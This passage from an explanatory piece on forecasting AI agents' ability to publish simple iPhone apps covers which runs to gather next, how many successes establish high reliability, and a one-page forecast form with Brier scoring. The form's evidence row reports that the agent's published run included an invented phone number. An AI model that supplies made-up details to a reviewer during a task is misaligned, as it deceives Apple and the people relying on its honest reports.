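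Multiplying 25–47% by 0.8 gives a range of 20–38%, and a single forecast of about 30%. With the lenient rule, the same steps give 48–70%. Two forecasters who agree on all the evidence could therefore arrive at ranges that don't overlap because they define "unaided" differently. Settling the rule takes a few minutes and matters more here than any refinement of the statistics.

### Which evidence to get next

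Ten more runs of the original agent would improve this forecast the most. Nine successes would raise the chance of at least eight successes in the following ten runs from 9% to 59%, while only three would lower it to about 1.5%. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the software could cut the monitoring cost by a factor of ten. Ten runs would then cost about $1,200, not much more than the first run did.

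An outside tester would add the most by setting the grading rule in advance and applying it to additional runs. Outsiders can already regrade the original run from the published logs with almost no effort, but that still leaves only one run.

A fresh task would be the best choice for forecasting agents' work in general, as the research follow-up showed, but it would provide little evidence about whether the agent can publish ten simple apps. An outside tester could combine all three by asking for ten different apps, including one or two with features that Apple's reviewers often question.

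High reliability takes many more runs to establish. If an agent's true success rate were 98%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.98^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 149. It therefore takes 149 successes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is above 98%.

| Success rate to show | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 |
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 95% | 59 |
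| Above 98% | 149 |
| Above 99% | 299 |

If one run fails, showing 98% reliability takes 236 runs instead of 149. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would have only a 22% chance of completing 149 runs without a failure, so a good agent will usually need the longer test. At the original cost per run, 149 runs would cost about $148,000. They would also fill Apple's queue with test apps, which the CRUX team avoided even in its dry runs. Evidence of very high reliability on a task like this will probably have to come from records of ordinary use that include the failures.

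### A form for recording the forecast

A written record stops a forecaster from changing the question after seeing the answer. It also makes scoring possible. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the answer is no and 0.49 if it is yes, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so it helps to keep the forms and average the scores.

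The form below fits on one page. The right-hand column fills it in for the app forecast.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Date of forecast** | 5 December 2026 |
| **Question** | Will the best publicly available agent succeed in at least 8 of 10 fresh runs, each with a different simple iPhone app? |
| **Dates** | All runs start in May 2027. Each app has 30 days to appear in the App Store. |
| **What counts as success** | Apple publishes the app, its main features work, and the agent gives Apple no false information. |
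| **Help allowed** | Setting up accounts beforehand, steps that Apple reserves for a person, and restarts after a software crash. Any other help makes the run a failure. |
| **Evidence** | One published run after two dry runs, at a cost of $991, with one avoidable intervention and one invented phone number. |
| **Starting probability** | 27%, from a uniform prior |
| **Adjustments** | Run counted as a failure: 9%. A year of progress: 25–47%. Risk from Apple's review: 20–38%. |
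| **Forecast** | 30% |
| **What would raise it** | Nine or more successes in ten new runs under these rules: to at least 60%. |
| **What would lower it** | Three or fewer successes in ten new runs: to about 10%. A ban by Apple on apps submitted by agents: to almost zero. |
| **Who decides** | An outside tester who reads the logs and hasn't made a forecast |
| **If nobody runs the test** | The question is void, and the forecast gets no score. |
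| **Score** | Brier score: 0.49 if yes, 0.09 if no |
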